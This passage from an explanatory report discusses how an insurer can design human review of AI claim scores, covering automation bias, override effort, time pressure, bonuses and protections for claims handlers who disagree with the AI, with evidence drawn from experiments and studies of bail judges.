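Requiring a reason for every override could make handlers think, but it could also discourage them from overriding. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the other half. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

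The experiment tested the effort of entering a number, so a written reason might have a different effect. The safest design is to require about the same effort to accept a decision as to override it. For example, handlers could select a supporting document whether they accept a denial or override it.

Explanations from the AI do not replace the handler's own reasons. According to *Trusting the Tool*, such explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. For the burst-pipe claim, a link to the relevant line of the plumber's report would probably help more than a fluent paragraph explaining the high score.

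The evidence on whether more time helps is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure increases automation bias in some studies but not in others. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the time participants spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy before adjusting for other differences. After adjustment, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more right answers. Participants chose how long to spend, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a company gave them more time.

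A compulsory two-minute timer might therefore do little except make handlers wait. The insurer could instead give some handlers fewer claims for a month and compare both measures with their colleagues'. Paying for accuracy may not help either. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only £0.75.

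### Protecting staff who disagree

A handler may see that a recommendation is wrong and still accept it because disagreeing is risky. Handlers can blame the software if they follow the score and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, but they are held responsible for a mistaken override.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence that people respond to such pressures. When bail judges received recommendations to be lenient, lenient decisions became 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the borderline. Albright suggests that a recommendation may reduce the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. The same protection could make a handler more willing to follow a wrong score.

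Closer scrutiny doesn't necessarily make people better at deciding when to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves from criticism without making better decisions.

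No study here tests whether protecting staff who disagree improves their overrides. The case for protecting them rests on this indirect evidence and on the interviews in which professionals were reluctant to challenge their employer. The insurer could easily stop setting targets for override rates and judge handlers on a sample of their decisions, including those where they agreed with the score. Handlers should have to explain accepting an obviously wrong denial, just as they would have to explain wrongly overriding a good one.
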